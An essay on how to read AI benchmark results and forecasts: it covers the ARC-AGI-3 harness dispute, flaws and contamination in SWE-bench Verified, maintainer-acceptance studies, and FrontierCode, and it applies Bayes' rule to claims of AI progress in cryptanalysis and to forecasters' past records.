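The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a serious problem for OpenAI's claims about GPT-6. The criticism is fair if someone presents 99.9% as a score achieved under the same conditions as every other model's. But ARC Prize describes the adapted harness as supplying memory, not rules or solutions for the games, and the people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had just been thinking. The adapted score is probably the better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

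ARC Prize still wants a future general AI to succeed with the standard harness, but it now publishes scores for both standard and adapted harnesses. Both are useful because they can rank models differently. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. On ARC Prize's main list, Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, presumably with an adapted harness, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

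The setup had already caused an argument in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, well behind Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran the test with its own memory features and said its model came out ahead. Comparing July's 7.8% with September's 99.9% would therefore credit the new model with gains that the old one could partly have achieved with a different harness. The official scores, 7.8% and 62.7%, are a better comparison, and they still show a very large improvement in eight weeks.

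Giving Astra a place to write and run code changed the task more. It wrote programs for individual games, including one to find routes through a maze and another to predict where guards would walk. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not treat Astra's results with code as comparable with theirs.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. This expectation proved wrong within six months, though ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence. Unlike most work, the games have fixed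 goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Coding benchmarks are closer to real work, since their problems come from real software. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on an issue that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI receives the issue description and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used for grading. It has to pass all of them, including some that check that the problem is gone and others that check that everything else still works.

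OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 problems from the older SWE-bench, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the slowdown reflected the limits of the models or of the test.

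OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A programmer who fixed the issue correctly but chose another name would fail. Other tests check for fixes to bugs that the description leaves out.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were found to be flawed. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would already be close to the limit. That limit is approximate because some flawed problems may be solvable and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's problems.

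Models could also pass some flawed tests because they had seen the answers, since the projects are public and companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed it knew of the option from the project's later release notes. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this kind of memory, all three reproduced details of the original problems or fixes.

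Bad tests made models look worse than they were, while memorised answers made them look better. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and their balance can change from one model to the next. A gain of a few points near the top of the score range could therefore come from better programming or from more memorised answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

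### Would anyone accept the code?

Even a flawless set of tests leaves out much of what programmers look for in a change. The maintainers of an open-source project read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it (add it to the official code). They may reject working code that is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or will cause trouble later.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR used that rate as the human standard and scaled the AI results to match. A model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would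 score 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average than under automatic grading. Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic problems, but others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the issue.

METR cautions that each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the one-half figure is out of date as an estimate for today's models. METR also found that maintainer approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak and disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

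An earlier METR study found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised many people, because the best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the result is slightly less surprising given that code can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer.

### FrontierCode and the 49.1% score

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before merging. A solution scores zero if it misses any essential requirement, and can still lose marks for matters such as readability if it meets them all.

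One task asks the AI to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The solution failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of each warning. An ordinary test of the output would not have caught this, because the program printed the right text.

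The first results, from June 2026, were far below the same models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, which The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, hardest 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

SWE-bench Pro, the easier test, ranked the models in the same order as FrontierCode but was a poor guide to the size of the gap between them. Fable 5 scored one and a half times as high as Gemini on SWE-bench Pro and six times as high on FrontierCode. The choice of tasks also matters, since Opus 4.8's score rises from 13.4% to 51.8% on the full set of 150.

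In October Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode, with larger tasks and more requirements. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares it with the previous version, 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5%, losing about a sixth of its score, while the open model Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%, losing three fifths. Cognition had made the same kind of work more demanding, and the strongest models kept most of their score, unlike o3 on the second ARC-AGI.

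Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its solutions that maintainers would accept must be at least that high and is probably higher, because acceptable solutions can lose marks for smaller faults.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because Cognition's reviewers found cases the original programmers had missed. METR's maintainers likewise approved only 68% of human changes that their own projects had merged. A good human programmer would probably score well below 100% on FrontierCode. A human score on the same tasks, like the one ARC Prize collected for its games, would make Fable 5.2's 49.1% much easier to interpret.

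## Turning a weakened result into a forecast

A benchmark score or a new attack becomes a forecast only when someone decides what it makes more probable, and by how much. Bayes' rule combines that judgement with what the forecaster already believed. In odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

or, written out,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H)).

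H is a hypothesis, such as "this AI can do research", and E is the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability the forecaster gave H before seeing E, and the posterior, P(H | E), is the probability after seeing it. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of seeing E if H is false. The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H). Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and odds of 5 mean a probability of 5/6, or 83%.

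### One attack, two forecasts

Suppose a company announces that its AI model has improved the best known attack on a cipher with some of its rounds removed. The table applies this evidence to two hypotheses. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | AI will force the replacement of a deployed cipher within a year | This model can do research-level cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2% | 20% |
| Prior odds | 0.0204 | 0.25 |
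| Chance of this evidence if true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of this evidence if false | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 20 |
| Posterior odds | 0.0367 | 5 |
| Posterior | 3.5% | 83% |

The forecast about the cipher rises by only 1.5 percentage points. Cryptanalysts often improve reduced-round attacks on ciphers that then stay in use for decades, so this evidence has a 50% chance of appearing even if nobody will have to replace the cipher. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 2, and no result of this kind could raise the forecast above 3.9%.

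The forecast about the model changes completely. A capable model might still miss the attack, so the table puts its chance of finding it at 60%. An incapable model would hardly ever find it, and the 3% allows for luck, undisclosed human help and uncaught mistakes.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Cipher replaced | Model capable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 83% |
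| Prior half as large | 1.8% | 69% |
| Prior twice as large | 7.0% | 93% |
| Chance of the evidence if true, lower by 0.1 | 3.2% | 81% |
| Chance of the evidence if false, higher by 0.1 | 3.0% | 54% |

The forecast about the cipher depends mostly on the prior. The forecast about the model is most sensitive to the chance that an incapable model would have produced the same announcement. Adding 0.1 to that chance more than quadruples it, while subtracting 0.1 from the chance that a capable model would have produced the announcement barely changes the forecast. Anyone judging an AI's ability should therefore spend most of their effort on how else the result could have come about.

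### When only the successes are public

Suppose the company tried 20 ciphers and announced only the one that worked. The evidence is then that the model succeeded at least once in 20 attempts. If an incapable model has a 3% chance on each cipher, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once 46% of the time, while a capable model almost certainly will. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2.2, and the posterior from 83% to 35%.

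A long list of successes is harder to explain by luck. In July Anthropic announced improved attacks on seven designs without saying how many it had tried. Even with 100 attempts, a model with a 3% chance on each would succeed seven or more times only about 3% of the time. Three of the seven gains were smaller than tenfold and may have been easier to find, so the real chance of seven successes could be higher, but luck alone is still a poor explanation.

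Choosing the weakening after seeing the results raises the chance of having a success to report, just as trying many targets does. A researcher who considers three round counts, three sets of attacker powers and two goals has 18 versions of one cipher to try, and a success on any of them might count as a record. Because the versions are closely related, they offer fewer chances than 18 separate ciphers would, but many more than the one version announced would.

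If nobody can run the attack, the only evidence is somebody's claim to have one. Suppose an incapable model produces a convincing but wrong attack 10% of the time. The chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false then rises from 0.03 to 0.13, which lowers the posterior to 54%. If outside experts catch nine out of ten of these errors, that chance falls to 0.04 and the posterior rises to 79%. The month of checking that followed Claude's attack on seven-round AES made a difference of roughly this size.

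### What makes a result stronger evidence

When researchers fix the target in advance and publish the failures, readers don't have to guess how many attempts went unreported. CryptanalysisBench did this with its 191 tasks.

A method that doesn't depend on the weakening matters mostly for forecasts about the full-strength version. Suppose an attack works at every size of a cipher and is close to practical at the standard size. A forecaster might estimate a 40% chance of seeing this evidence if the cipher will soon have to be replaced, and a 2% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 20, as it was for the model's ability, but the prior is 2% instead of 20%, so the posterior is 29% instead of 83%. A scaling artefact, by contrast, has a ratio of about 1 for the full-strength version, because the flaw exists only in the weakened one.

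Whether the AI worked unaided matters mostly for forecasts about the AI. If an expert chose the approach and corrected the mistakes, they could have succeeded even with an incapable model.

Independently rerunning an attack rules out an error, while a separate attack on the same target, like GPT-5.6's on HAWK, makes luck a less likely explanation.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two results is valid only if the results are independent, both assuming the hypothesis is true and assuming it is false. In that case, two results with a ratio of 20 each give a combined ratio of 400, which raises a 20% prior to 99%. If the same expert guided both, the results are not independent, because the expert's guidance could explain both.

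### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A genuine success sets a lower bound on capability, but a failure sets only a weak upper bound. With the illustrative figures above, a capable model fails 40% of the time and an incapable one 97% of the time. A success therefore multiplies the odds by 20, while a failure divides them by only 2.4, taking the forecast from 20% to 9%. Poor elicitation weakens the evidence from a failure further, as Claude's first runs on AES showed. Unlike a success, a failure also goes out of date when a better model arrives.

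The best published score can underestimate what current models can do collectively. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best model at the end of 2025 had solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, but that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch had tested. The 87% may include lucky guesses and memorised answers, so it isn't a score any one system would have achieved.

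The lower bound applies to what the model, people, tools and budget can do together on the task they attempted. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, AI scored 1.13 in 2025, where 1 is the level of human experts. Epoch AI points out that these problems are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The score is a lower bound on ability at short research problems and does not show whether AI could do a researcher's job.

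### What forecasters expected

In 2021, forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they greatly underestimated progress.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on three language and mathematics benchmarks. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists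 24.6%.

Bayes' rule can also be used to compare forecasters. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' on each of the four questions and multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. That figure is much too high because multiplying treats the outcomes as independent, and the same rapid improvement in AI models contributed to all four. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

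Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did in 2024. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

More recent forecasts have a mixed record. *AI Digest* surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most of them followed AI and expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions over 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters. The table includes LEAP forecasts from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A time horizon is the length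 of software task that an AI completes with a given success rate, measured by the hours a human expert would need.

| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
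| AI Digest survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The best score jumped from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had much less progress left to predict. The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high partly because the test was faulty. Epoch AI doubted this, citing estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but OpenAI's audit put the share at about 16%, which would make the forecast of 88% higher than any model could fairly score.

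The LiveCodeBench result also needs some caution because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the resulting score of 33% put it about five years ahead of the experts' median forecast.

### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

Forecasters did worst on the most famous mathematics problems. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

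In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a year before that announcement, experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2030. The optimists pointed to gold medals at the Olympiad and rising FrontierMath scores. Others replied that gifted school students can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They were right that the problems differ, but that difference was a poor reason to expect a long wait.

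Todd made a similar mistake. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

Some of the low forecasts may still count as correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027, mainly because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. His 2% is therefore weak evidence of what he thought AI could do.

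Mayland gave most weight to a statement from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. A different company announced the solution, about two months later than Hassabis had suggested. A statement from someone with a commercial interest can still be strong evidence if they know about unpublished work.

### Have sceptics been too sceptical?

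There are good reasons to distrust demonstrations. The early translation and chess forecasts were wrong by decades, and bold predictions still often fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five prominent predictions had come true. That is a weak sample, because an unsigned website picked the five for their prominence, but careful forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%.

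Scepticism has also gone out of date quickly. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) judged that they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Forecasting Research Institute had also found in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark. Even some of the most bullish forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the speed at which AI was accelerating AI research "very unexpected" and put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

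Both sides can be right, because they are mostly arguing about different parts of the calculation. The sceptics' best arguments concern the likelihood ratio, since a result on a weakened problem may be almost as probable when the full problem is not about to be solved as when it is. The recent record mainly concerns the prior, because forecasters underestimated progress from all sources combined. The remedy is to start from a higher prior without treating every demonstration as strong evidence. For example, tripling the 2% prior for the deployed cipher gives a posterior of 10%, a bigger change than the attack justified.

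How far to raise the prior depends on the question. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters who did well on AI capabilities did much worse on politics, the economy and culture. Replacing a cipher depends on standards bodies, governments and companies as well as mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that accuracy on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

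### Questions to ask about a new claim

Settling the likelihoods before a result arrives helps because nobody yet has a reason to defend or dismiss it. METR (2025) tried something similar with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what various hypothetical test results would imply about future AI progress. Otherwise, people can look at the same evidence and disagree as much as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament changed neither side's views much.

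Even the meaning of a published percentage needs checking. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress had happened, and the institute corrected the wording.

These questions cover each part of the calculation:

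- Is the claim about the full-strength problem or about the AI, and what would count as its coming true? The answer defines H.
- How probable was H before the announcement, given the history of similar problems and the recent pace of AI? This is P(H).
- If H were true, how likely would this particular result be? This is P(E | H).
- How many targets did the researchers try, and how many attempts failed? Unreported failures raise P(E | not H).
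- Did they choose the target and the weakening before they saw any results? If not, P(E | not H) is higher.
- Does the method still work without the weakening? If it doesn't, and H concerns the full-strength problem, P(E | not H) is close to P(E | H).
- Has anyone run the attack or checked the proof independently? If not, P(E | not H) has to include the chance of a mistake.
- What did people contribute? If H concerns the AI's ability, expert help raises P(E | not H).
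- If the AI failed, how much time, computing and encouragement did it have? A capable AI often fails a brief test, so P(E | H) can be high even for a failure.
- Does the result share a model, an expert or a checker with evidence already in the forecast? If so, multiplying the likelihood ratios counts some of that evidence twice.
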